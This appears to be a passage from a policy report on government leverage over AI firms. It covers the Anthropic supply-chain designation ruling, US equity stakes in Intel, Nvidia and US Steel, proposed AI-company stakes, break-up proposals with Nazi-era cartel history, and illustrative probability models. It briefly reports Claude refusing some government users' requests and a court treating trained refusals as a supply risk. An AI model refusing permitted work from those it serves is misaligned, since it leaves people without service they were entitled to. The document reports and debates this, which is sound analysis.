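Hegseth confirmed the designation on 3 June after considering Anthropic's objections, and the company responded with a second petition. The D.C. Circuit rejected both petitions in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

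The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the definition covers only people with hostile intentions. Katsas disagreed. He read "manipulate" as to arrange or control skilfully and "deny" as to decline to allow, so in his view neither word implies a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

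Katsas then applied that definition to Claude. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals had more than once blocked government users' requests. The questions about the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic has no remote off switch, but Katsas wrote that the military can't rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves.

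The majority also rejected the other objections. It held that Hegseth didn't have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor before deciding on a clean break, and that he could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards because the matter was urgent. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI.

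Henderson started from the same definition and drew the opposite conclusion. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words around it. People who sabotage a product or add malicious functions do so secretly, so the phrase should cover other acts of that kind. The law's history supported this reading, since Congress had been worried about what she called "nefarious actors". Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon its terms, and in her view Congress didn't mean to treat "honest and upfront enforcement" of contract terms as a security threat.

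She was also concerned about the effect on other suppliers. If a company is a risk whenever it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds too strict, then every supplier with such limits is a risk. Any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or face designation itself.

Both readings fit part of the text. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that it didn't require malice for the others. The change from "an adversary" in the 2010 law to "any person" in the 2018 one also supports the majority's reading. But ordinary terms of use fit oddly in a list that begins with sabotage, and under the majority's definition it is hard to think of a software supplier that would not be a risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though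 Congress's own statements showed which threats it had in mind.

The practical concerns are also fairly evenly matched. The majority pointed out that a supplier's honest motives won't help soldiers if their software refuses an order. But the Pentagon can deal with that risk by buying from someone else, without calling the first supplier a security threat. The designation went further because it also kept Claude out of other companies' work for the Pentagon.

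The two courts didn't directly contradict each other on the law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 definition. But they disagreed about why Hegseth acted: Lin concluded that he was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that he was responding to a refusal. The second explanation is worse for a company that wants to resist quietly, because it could keep its views to itself and still lose its contracts for refusing a contract clause.

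On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court hadn't announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse predicted that the court would agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands unless the court reverses the decision.

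Yahoo's defeat in 2008 gave officials a ruling to cite against other companies, and Anthropic's may do the same. Before the dispute, a developer that refused a contract term could reasonably have expected to lose the contract at worst.

### Costs, customers and supporters

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $25 million a quarter, or roughly 0.2 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Hegseth therefore had little power over the company as a customer, so almost all the danger came from what he might persuade other customers and partners to do.

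Anthropic kept growing, and the government cited the company's growth that spring as evidence that the designation hadn't harmed its reputation. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already blocked most of the penalties by then. We therefore can't tell how well the company would have coped without the courts.

Refusing also brought in customers. Anthropic said that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the announcement, and the app passed ChatGPT and Gemini to lead Apple's download charts in more than 20 countries. AI companies can't usually expect this benefit. Trump and Hegseth had publicized Anthropic's refusal, whereas a company that turned down a secret request would gain no customers by doing so.

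Anthropic could afford excellent lawyers, but many others also filed briefs on its side. In the D.C. Circuit, its supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, and technology trade associations whose members feared similar treatment. Only one brief supported the government. OpenAI and Google employees filed in a personal capacity, but neither company appears on the court's list in its own name.

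Anthropic also found allies inside the government within weeks, as Rozenshtein's theory predicts. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, a programme that used its new Mythos model to find weaknesses in important software before attackers could. It briefed officials at several agencies and gave the government access. On 17 April Amodei held talks at the White House that the company called productive. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using Mythos, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

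The government was excluding one of Anthropic's models as a security risk while adopting another to improve security. Mythos was apparently useful enough that officials preferred to work with Anthropic, much as GitHub's usefulness had protected it in China. Money can't explain the decision, since Anthropic itself paid for much of the work.

### What the Pentagon had to do without

Anthropic kept control of its own terms, so the state didn't capture it in this dispute. But its refusal denied the Pentagon very little in the long run. By June the military had moved most of its AI work to other models, and it could keep using Claude under the old terms during the phase-out. Amodei had offered all along to help with a handover. Apple was in a similar position in 2016, when the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone through Azimuth, a small firm.

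The Pentagon did lose some time. Three months after the break, during a war, up to a third of its AI work still ran on Claude. The military also gave up, at least for a while, the model its own officials had praised most highly. These setbacks were temporary, and they would have been smaller if the classified systems had already included models from more developers.

The refusal may have achieved more by making the argument public. Contract terms for military AI rarely attract much attention, and without the dispute few people would have known that "all lawful uses" could include studying purchased data about Americans. The attention probably put pressure on OpenAI to amend its agreement, although OpenAI said it had wanted similar protections from the start. The public still can't easily check how the military uses any developer's model, and even Anthropic couldn't check how the military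 used Anthropic's own.

A refusal would have been even less effective if there had been more developers, and having fewer would have made it more effective only if the remaining ones were willing to refuse. If Anthropic had been the only developer, the Pentagon could not have turned to OpenAI, but it would have had a much better reason to use the Defense Production Act.

### Whether owning the whole stack would have helped

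An integrated company would have had less to fear from the boycott. Google has its own chips and data centres, so Hegseth could not have threatened its computing supply by pressuring Amazon or Microsoft. Partners can also cause trouble for a company without meaning to punish it, as Amazon reportedly did when it alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

But an integrated company would have had more of its own business at risk. The 2018 law lets an agency bar contracts with a supplier, so a designation could threaten a company's military cloud contracts along with its model. If a company earned $100 million a year from the Pentagon for its model and another $2 billion for its cloud, refusing a clause would put 21 times as much revenue at risk as it would for a developer that sold only the model. Google could survive a loss of that size, which would be less than half a percent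 of its parent company's annual revenue, but the managers of its cloud business would still have a strong reason to argue for signing.

The Pentagon would also have found an integrated company harder to punish. Replacing a model took months, and replacing the cloud that other military software runs on would probably take much longer. Hegseth might therefore have excluded only the company's model or settled for a compromise. This was never tested, because no integrated company refused the Pentagon. Google was discussing classified work with the Pentagon while its employees were petitioning it to follow Anthropic.

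Anthropic's arrangement combined some advantages of both structures. It had little military revenue to lose, and its partners were large companies with lawyers and billions of dollars invested in its success. A small developer renting from the same cloud providers would have had only the first advantage. If Hegseth had announced the same boycott against such a company, Amazon and Microsoft might have dropped a minor customer to avoid a dispute with the Pentagon.

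## American government stakes in chip and AI companies

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic, but a government can also bargain with a company, offering money, a licence or relief from some other pressure in return for shares or revenue. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration held stakes in about 20 private companies by June 2026. That month, President Trump suggested taking stakes in the leading AI developers too. Because these deals need the company's consent, they may provide evidence on whether a few large firms are easier to win over than many small ones.

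### Intel, US Steel and Nvidia

Three deals from 2025 set the pattern.

| Company | What the government got | Legal basis | Its say over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel (June) | One special share with no claim on profits | The president's power to block foreign takeovers | One director, and vetoes over plant closures, moving jobs abroad and cuts to promised investment |
| Nvidia (August) | 15% of revenue from one chip's sales to China | Export licences | None as an owner |
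| Intel (August) | 9.9% of the shares | Grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip making | No director; votes with the board on most matters |

The US government acquired a tenth of Intel in exchange for money it had already promised the company. It bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, for a total of about $8.9 billion, according to Ranasinghe (2026), in *Trump Says He Regrets Not Asking For Bigger Stake In Intel*. All of the money came from grants that the Biden administration had awarded for new factories and military chips. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), the Trump administration has often taken stakes in exchange for federal money that originally didn't require companies to give up equity.

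Intel was poorly placed to refuse the deal. It had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024, and two weeks before the deal Trump had publicly told its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to Chinese companies. In CEOInterviews' *Donald Trump on government equity stakes*, Trump recalls telling Intel, "we'll help you, but you have to give us 10% of the company". Malay Mail (2026) reported that the stake was worth more than $50 billion by May 2026, and Trump said he should have asked for more.

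Nvidia, then the most valuable company in the world, also gave in. Since April 2025 it had needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier American export limits. In August it agreed to give the American government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales, and AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. If AMD alone had refused, it would have left the Chinese market to Nvidia.

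The legal basis for this arrangement was weak, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging for export licence applications. When the government cleared a more powerful Nvidia chip for China, it set its cut at 25 percent. In January 2026 it turned that cut into an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. Nvidia could afford to challenge the first deal in court and probably had a good case. But a lawsuit would have taken years, and even winning wouldn't have obliged the government to issue a licence.

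Japan's Nippon Steel wanted to buy US Steel for about $14.9 billion, but President Biden blocked the sale on national security grounds. Trump allowed it once the companies agreed to give the government its special share. He used a power from the Defense Production Act, and Hegseth later threatened to use a different part of the same law against Anthropic.

Within about ten weeks, the federal government reached terms with Intel, a struggling chip maker, Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, and U.S. Steel, which had a foreign buyer. The companies differed greatly in size and wealth, but each needed something only the government could give.

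### Owning shares and directing a company

The government has far more money in Intel than in US Steel, but far less control. At Intel it has no board seat and no special right to information, and it has promised to vote with the board on most matters. It has no claim on US Steel's profits, but the company needs the president's consent for a list of major decisions.

The government used that power within three months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive that Trump would use his veto, and US Steel dropped the plan. This may have been good for the town, but the state had made a business decision for a private firm, which fits this report's definition of capture.

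The percentage of a company that a government owns is a poor guide to its control. Votes, board seats, vetoes and access to inside information matter more, and a single share can carry all of them, much as China's golden shares do. With a passive shareholding, the state lacks these rights or agrees not to use them, and receives only part of the gains.

Even Intel's arrangement isn't entirely passive. The government can buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Intel's shares were worth well over $100 by May 2026, so giving up that majority would be expensive. This discourages Intel from separating its chip design from its chip making, so in this case the state has used a shareholding to keep a company integrated.

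### Three proposals for AI companies

On 2 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, reports that the government would gain voting shares and seats on the companies' boards, and that the revenue would pay for public goods and cash payments to citizens. Sanders's office estimated that the fund could eventually reach $7 trillion.

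Three days later Trump told reporters on Air Force One that the government might take stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and said he would meet the companies to discuss it. Their executives apparently hadn't heard of any meeting, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*, and by 8 June the White House had given no date or place. On 10 June Trump said he would soon host the industry's top "12 or 15 executives" to talk about "giving back something to the public", according to the *New York Times*, as quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

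OpenAI's Sam Altman began pitching a government stake to officials in early 2025, and in April 2026 the company published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund". On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed donating 5 percent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation of its March funding round. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage. The model for the proposal was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays state residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

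Techdirt dismisses the idea as Trump demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. That can't fully explain OpenAI's offer, since Altman's pitch was already more than a year old, but the timing suggests pressure played a part. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported that a week earlier OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and investors dislike uncertainty about what a company may release.

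The offer could make sense for OpenAI even if the company had no interest in sharing its wealth. Giving away 5 percent would pay for itself if it lowered by 10 percentage points the chance of losing half the company under a law like Sanders's, or by 25 points the chance of some other government decision that would cut OpenAI's value by a fifth. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* similarly calls the offer a hedge against something much larger.

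### Which companies agreed

OpenAI is the only developer known to have offered a stake.

| Company | Known position on a government stake |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Discussed donating 5% |
| Anthropic | Not in talks, according to unnamed sources; declined to comment |
| Google | Did not immediately answer Reuters in July |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Did not immediately answer Reuters in July |
| Meta | Named as a possible participant; no known response |

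Anthropic's position on a government stake is unclear. Nolan reports that Trump's June announcement surprised the company, and a source told Reuters in July that it had not discussed a stake with the administration. But R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites press reports of preliminary discussions with both OpenAI and Anthropic about buying shares or sharing profits. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic's conversations were about something other than shares. The company has supported the related idea of investment accounts for citizens, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

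There was still no deal when *TIME* interviewed Trump on 28 September. According to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), he ruled out nationalising the AI companies. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

One legal reason for the delay is that OpenAI has no CHIPS Act grants, which the government traded for shares in Intel's case. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), a deal with the AI developers would probably need an act of Congress. Nolan adds that the administration might instead route the shares through an affiliated body.

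### Were a few firms easier to co-opt?

An administration that wanted stakes in the leading AI developers would have to deal with only about five owners, and even Trump's larger guest list was short. OpenAI made the first approach itself. Collecting donated shares from three hundred developers would be much harder, because each would hope that the others would donate enough to satisfy the public, and the government would almost certainly need a law.

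But dealing with a few firms didn't produce a quick agreement. Nearly four months after Trump's remark on Air Force One, the government held no shares in any of the three companies he had named. Trump had no clear plan and perhaps no legal authority, so the delay isn't strong evidence that the companies resisted. It does suggest that having few firms makes talks easier to start but doesn't determine their outcome.

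Each firm's needs from the government seem to have mattered more. The Next Web contrasts Intel, which needed capital and had little room to negotiate, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't asking for a rescue. The two developers still needed the government's permission to offer their models. In June the government ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended access to them. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a government request. The government thus influenced when both companies released their main products, though it owned no shares in either.

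OpenAI's offer could have put its rivals in the position ITT was in after Western Union agreed to help the Army. If OpenAI gave the government a 5 percent stake, the government would profit from one developer while deciding which models all of them could release, and refusing would then look riskier to the others. OpenAI also had a reason to want its rivals to join, since donating wouldn't put it at a disadvantage if they all did the same.

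No other company is known to have followed, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have suffered for staying out. The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June, two days before the news of OpenAI's offer. Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September and praised him the next day. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, attributes the company's earlier troubles partly to its decision not to court the administration as other technology firms had. By autumn, Anthropic had repaired some of the relationship without giving up any equity, although the Pentagon's designation remained in force.

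Rivals may still come under pressure. OpenAI has so far only made an offer, which gives them much less to fear than a completed deal would.

### Should the public own part of the industry?

Supporters of public stakes argue that the public helped to create the companies' wealth. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), they say that the leading models draw on decades of publicly funded research and that export controls and federal computing support protect the companies that make them. If AI replaces a large share of human work, wages may fall while the value of AI companies rises, and shares would give everyone a claim on that value. Some also want a stake to give the public a say in how companies use their most powerful systems.

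The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and arguing that a few oligarchs shouldn't control it. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, opposes nationalisation but predicted in June that it would become the left's mainstream position within two years, according to Constantin's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026).

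The main objection is that government ownership combines corporate and state power, which ought to check each other. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social control. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, objects that equity stakes, like outright ownership, assume AI is too important to leave to competing companies. Critics also point out that the government would profit from firms it regulates. This conflict of interest could make officials too lenient as easily as it could make companies too obedient, so a passive stake may give firms more influence over the state than it gives the state over them.

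According to Axios, Sacks also worried about what Democrats might do with the stakes if they returned to power. The same concern applies to either party, because a company that trusts the current president might grant him a veto that his successors would inherit. When Trump leaves office, his rights over US Steel pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

The government could share the wealth without any of this control, through non-voting shares or through a tax, which Thierer prefers. Public accountability is harder to separate from state direction, because the votes a public shareholder needs to hold a company to account also let it give the company orders. The president would have less control over those votes if they were cast by trustees he can't dismiss rather than by officials he appoints. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told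 Nolan that neither the OpenAI plan nor the Sanders plan had settled who would sit on the fund's board or whether OpenAI's donated shares would carry votes.

Whether fragmentation makes state capture easier matters most for Sanders's bill, which would give one fund half the stock of companies that now compete. If the government controlled the fund's votes, it could use the companies' boards to make them act as one, for example by asking one company to supply another with computing power or having all of them turn away the same customer. Breaking up the companies afterwards wouldn't undo this, because shareholders normally receive shares in every piece. Breaking them up beforehand would help only if some of the pieces were too small for the bill's tax to apply.

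## Proposals to separate chips, cloud and models

Most scholars who want to break up the AI industry worry that large companies will misuse their power, not that a government will take control of them. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a few firms could overcharge customers, copy smaller companies' products and use their wealth to gain political influence. But their remedies would also change how easily a government could direct the industry.

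Narechania and Sitaraman's main proposal would separate cloud computing from the layers above it. A company that ran data centres could no longer train models or sell applications. It would sell computing power for all kinds of uses, much as a utility sells electricity. The precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake. Such a rule is fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. They leave open whether chips and cloud should stay together, so Google might keep designing chips for its own data centres but have to give up Gemini.

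They also discuss rules that don't require a break-up, and their earlier policy brief adds licensing. The last column of the table below gives the likely effect on state power, which isn't their main concern.

| Rule | What it would do | Likely effect on state power |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiscrimination | Make cloud companies serve all customers on equal terms | Officials would find it harder to get a developer cut off |
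| Interoperability | Let customers move easily between clouds | Losing one cloud would hurt a developer less |
| Licensing | Make some companies get permission to operate | Officials could threaten to withdraw the permission |
| Public cloud | Have the government offer computing power alongside private companies | Developers would gain a supplier, and the state would gain its own data centres |

A nondiscrimination rule might have helped Anthropic in February 2026, when Hegseth announced that military contractors must stop doing business with the company. Amazon could have answered that the law required it to serve Anthropic. The rule would work best against informal government pressure, since Congress could write an exception into the law. It would also require cloud companies to serve the Pentagon, even on military projects they disliked.

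Licensing would instead give the state more leverage. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest that cloud companies might have to verify their customers' identities, and that applications might have to register with the model or cloud they use. These are reasonable safety measures, but they would also show officials whom to pressure and give them a way to threaten those companies. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, goes furthest and lists a nationalised supply of computing power as a last resort. The state would then own the layer that every developer needs, as it did in Egypt.

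### German cartels and the Nazi state

The belief that concentrated industry helps dictators has influenced American competition policy since the Second World War. By one historian's estimate, Germany had four cartel agreements in 1865 and 2,100 in 1930. (In a cartel, separately owned firms agree on prices or output instead of competing.) President Roosevelt called the German cartels weapons of economic warfare, and in 1945 the American occupation government set up a Decartelization Branch to dismantle them. The branch had up to 94 lawyers and investigators but broke up only one giant company, the chemical maker IG Farben. The military governor, Lucius Clay, cared more about German recovery, and the programme effectively ended in 1949. Its findings still helped supporters of the Celler-Kefauver Act, which tightened American merger law in 1950.

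The law professor Daniel Crane studied the branch's archives. His *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020) concludes that German big business mostly didn't support Hitler before he became chancellor in January 1933, but that the concentration of industry then helped him seize total power.

Hitler was still fairly weak in early 1933. His party held three of the eleven cabinet posts, and he didn't fully control the army until August 1934. *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (Crane, 2023) describes how big companies could help him in the meantime. On 20 February 1933, Hitler promised several dozen industrialists that he would destroy the Marxists and rearm Germany, and they donated three million Reichsmarks. IG Farben had 120,000 employees and owned newspapers. By May Day, it was lining up its workers to hear Nazi speeches.

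Crane argues that Hitler would have found this bargain much harder to strike with many small firms. Each would have had little to offer him, and he couldn't have promised them all lasting monopoly profits, because that would have meant suppressing many competitors. An American government could make a similar promise to a leading AI developer, since it can delay a rival's model or refuse a rival's export licence.

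The cartels are even more relevant to a break-up, because their members had separate owners. A decree of July 1933 let the economics minister force firms into cartels, and another in 1936 made the cartels part of the state's administration. Officials also used them to monitor business. The Decartelization Branch thought a war economy benefited greatly from dealing with "a few large organizations" that already had detailed information about production. Separate ownership gave firms little protection once the state could group them together by decree.

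Historians dispute parts of this account. Henry Turner found that most of big business's political money went to Hitler's conservative opponents, and that small businessmen, under pressure from cartels and unions, supported Hitler more. Crane accepts much of this but answers that an industry's structure can help a dictator whatever its owners want. That is plausible but hard to test, because we can't observe what would have happened in Germany with smaller firms. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, quotes a similar objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who says a well-known book on IG Farben describes how the company profited from Nazi aims, not how concentration brings such regimes to power.

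Historians also disagree about how much control the Nazi regime had over firms. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that firms still had ample room to plan their own production and investment. Even for war projects, the state generally offered them a choice of contracts instead of using force. *German Industry in the Nazi Period*, a 2008 collection that Buchheim edited, also finds that firms had a high degree of autonomy, but adds that the regime manipulated business conditions to promote its war aims. The historian Peter Hayes called Buchheim and Scherner's propositions "half-truths". In his view, the lack of central planning diverts attention from a spiral of state intervention.

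The two sides may partly be describing the same thing. A steel company that could choose between several arms contracts had some freedom, but the government had made arms the best business available to it. Companies could also refuse only up to a point. According to Mises Wire, which a free-market institute publishes, the state built its own works at Salzgitter, in an area where private industry resisted its directives, and the plant became the largest in Europe. In 1942 Hitler told Joseph Goebbels that industrialists who wouldn't submit would lose their plants.

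The German case is good evidence that a government can use concentrated industry, especially before it has full control of the state. It is weaker evidence for a new break-up law because, as Crane himself points out, modern antitrust law would already forbid most of what created Germany's concentration. American AI developers compete hard with one another, and no court would enforce a cartel agreement between them.

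### Large firms as national assets

The usual national security argument against a break-up is about research capacity and has little to do with whether companies could refuse the government. *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, puts the research spending of the five largest American technology companies at over $150 billion a year, more than any country spends except the United States and China. ITIF says that breaking them up would splinter this capacity, and that the companies produce "strategic national security assets". Laskai and Foster (2024) agree that size brings global influence, which can help the government in foreign policy, but warn that unaccountable private power can damage democracy.

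On this argument, the state should protect giants because they are useful to it. But a company's usefulness to the state is no reason to expect it to refuse the state's demands, and a government may be less willing to accept a refusal from a company it regards as an asset. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic on the grounds that it was such an asset.

Sitaraman replies that competition would serve the state better. He cites a 2019 finding that 67 percent of 183 contracts for major weapons had no competition, and argues that the Pentagon becomes dependent on suppliers it can't replace. This is a good argument about prices and quality, but the ability to replace a supplier also let the Pentagon do without Claude. Competition therefore makes a supplier's refusal less effective, which is a drawback for anyone who wants refusals to matter.

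He has a better answer to the claim that monopoly profits make companies independent. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were rich and still expanded in China, and in 2018 Google proposed a search engine that would have complied with Chinese censorship. *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick, 2022), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, makes a similar complaint. Rich companies often want more business, and a government that controls access to a large market can use that to influence them.

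The threat of a break-up would also give the government leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a proposal that any break-up should protect national security, that federal authorities should run the cases, and that Congress should hear from security experts. If the Pentagon could help decide which companies stayed whole, a company that feared a break-up would have good reason to please it. AT&T benefited from Pentagon support against a break-up in the 1950s, and the NSA later described the company as an exceptionally willing partner, though nobody has shown that the support led to the cooperation.

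### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. They compare an industry of three integrated firms, each owning chips, cloud and a model, with an industry of nine separate firms, three in each layer. The comparison assumes that each firm decides independently and refuses a government demand half the time.

Suppose the government wants a complete stack for a military project, and each firm independently agrees to help with probability 0.5. With three integrated firms, the government needs only one to agree, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. In a separated industry with three firms in each layer, it needs at least one willing firm in all three layers. The chance of that is 0.875³ = 0.67, so separation makes this demand harder to satisfy.

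But smaller firms may be less able to refuse. If the separated firms refuse only 30 percent of the time, the government finds a willing firm in a given layer with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, and in all three layers with probability 0.973³ = 0.92. The two industries are equally easy to capture when the separated firms refuse about 35 percent of the time.

Now suppose the government wants to stop companies from offering something, and full compliance in any one layer is enough. If each firm has a 50 percent chance of refusing, the three integrated firms all comply with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. In the separated industry, the government succeeds if all three firms in any of the three layers comply, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.125)³ = 0.33. At a refusal rate of 30 percent, the probabilities rise to 0.7³ = 0.343 for the integrated industry and 1 − (1 − 0.343)³ = 0.72 for the separated one.

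| Chance that the government succeeds | Integrated, 50% refuse | Separated, 50% refuse | Separated, 30% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a full stack | 0.875 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Suppressing something | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The separated firms would have to refuse about 65 percent of the time to resist suppression as well as the integrated firms do. Separation by layer therefore makes suppression easier unless it also makes firms much more willing to refuse. Egypt's government benefited from the same weakness when it needed the cooperation of only the few companies with links abroad. A government might not even need every firm in a layer if it could ignore those with few users, as the politician does in Trombetta and Rossignoli's model.

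The figure of 0.67 probably overstates the benefit of separation. It assumes that chip makers and cloud companies judge each government project on its merits, but they normally sell to whoever pays. If they never refuse, only the model companies' decisions matter, and the government's chance returns to 0.875. Ordinary contracts can also join separately owned companies into one system, as they did in the Pentagon's Maven tool.

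A nondiscrimination rule for the cloud layer would stop cloud companies from refusing to serve the government, but also from dropping a developer at the government's request. If every other firm refused the government half the time, the government's chance of getting a full stack would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, and its chance of suppressing something would fall from 0.33 to 0.23.

The figures also depend heavily on the firms deciding independently. If all the firms copied whichever one decided first, every figure in the 50 percent columns would become 0.5, and breaking up the industry would change nothing.

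### When one firm supplies all the others

Advanced chips come close to having a single supplier. Even Google, which designs its own, depends on outside factories, so the comparison is more realistic if both industries depend on one chip supplier that they don't own. The integrated firms then own only the cloud and the models. All firms, including the chip supplier, again refuse half the time.

| Chance that the government succeeds | Cloud and models integrated | All layers separated |
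|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a full stack | 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.44 | 0.5 × 0.875² = 0.38 |
| Suppressing something | 1 − 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.56 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.875² = 0.62 |

The two structures now perform almost equally. A single supplier can block a capability demand that many companies would have met, but it can also carry out a suppression demand by itself. If the government can always make that supplier comply, suppression succeeds every time, no matter how the rest of the industry is organised.

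A chip supplier has less immediate power than these figures suggest. Chips already in a data centre keep working, so a government that wants to use them doesn't need the supplier's consent. Cutting off new chips would weaken a developer over months or years, whereas a cloud company can disconnect a customer much faster.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments find computing power easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold and a regulator can count, and training a leading model takes thousands of them in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps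 in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each sensitive product in the nuclear supply chain.

Belfield would use this control for safety. Developers would have to accept risk assessments and inspections, and a company that refused couldn't get enough chips to train a leading model. That might be a sensible way to prevent a dangerous training run, but officials could use the same control to punish a developer for criticising them or refusing a military contract. Sastry and colleagues list centralisation of power among the risks, and recommend exempting small-scale computing and putting legal safeguards on every control. They also discuss multiparty control, under which no party could approve a risky training run alone.

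Separating the layers would do little about this chokepoint because it wouldn't create another chip maker. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, counts computing resources as one of four chokepoints in AI, along with data, model access and product distribution, and proposes more competition among computing providers. In the separated industry above, going from one chip supplier to three would cut the chance of suppression from 0.62 to 0.33. It would also raise the chance of a successful capability demand from 0.38 to 0.67, because the government would have more suppliers to choose from.

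Corrigan also worries that a few similar companies building similar models could share the same blind spots. He is writing about innovation and security, but the concern also applies to whether companies refuse government demands. Three developers with the same investors, suppliers and government customers are likely to give in to the same threats.

### One AI project or several

Some researchers have considered the opposite approach, combining the leading AI developers into one project. Belfield proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies that would gradually absorb the remaining projects. He thinks it could be more secure, more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects led by large technology companies or a single country.

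*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how an American government might centralise AGI development without buying any companies, but takes no position on whether it should. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can control the distribution of essential materials and services and make firms accept defence contracts. He might use those powers to reserve so much computing power for the government's project that nobody else could train a leading model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

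The number of companies would hardly matter to such a plan. The president could take chips from one firm, data centres from another and engineers' work from a third. Taking them all from Google might be quicker, but separate ownership wouldn't stop him.

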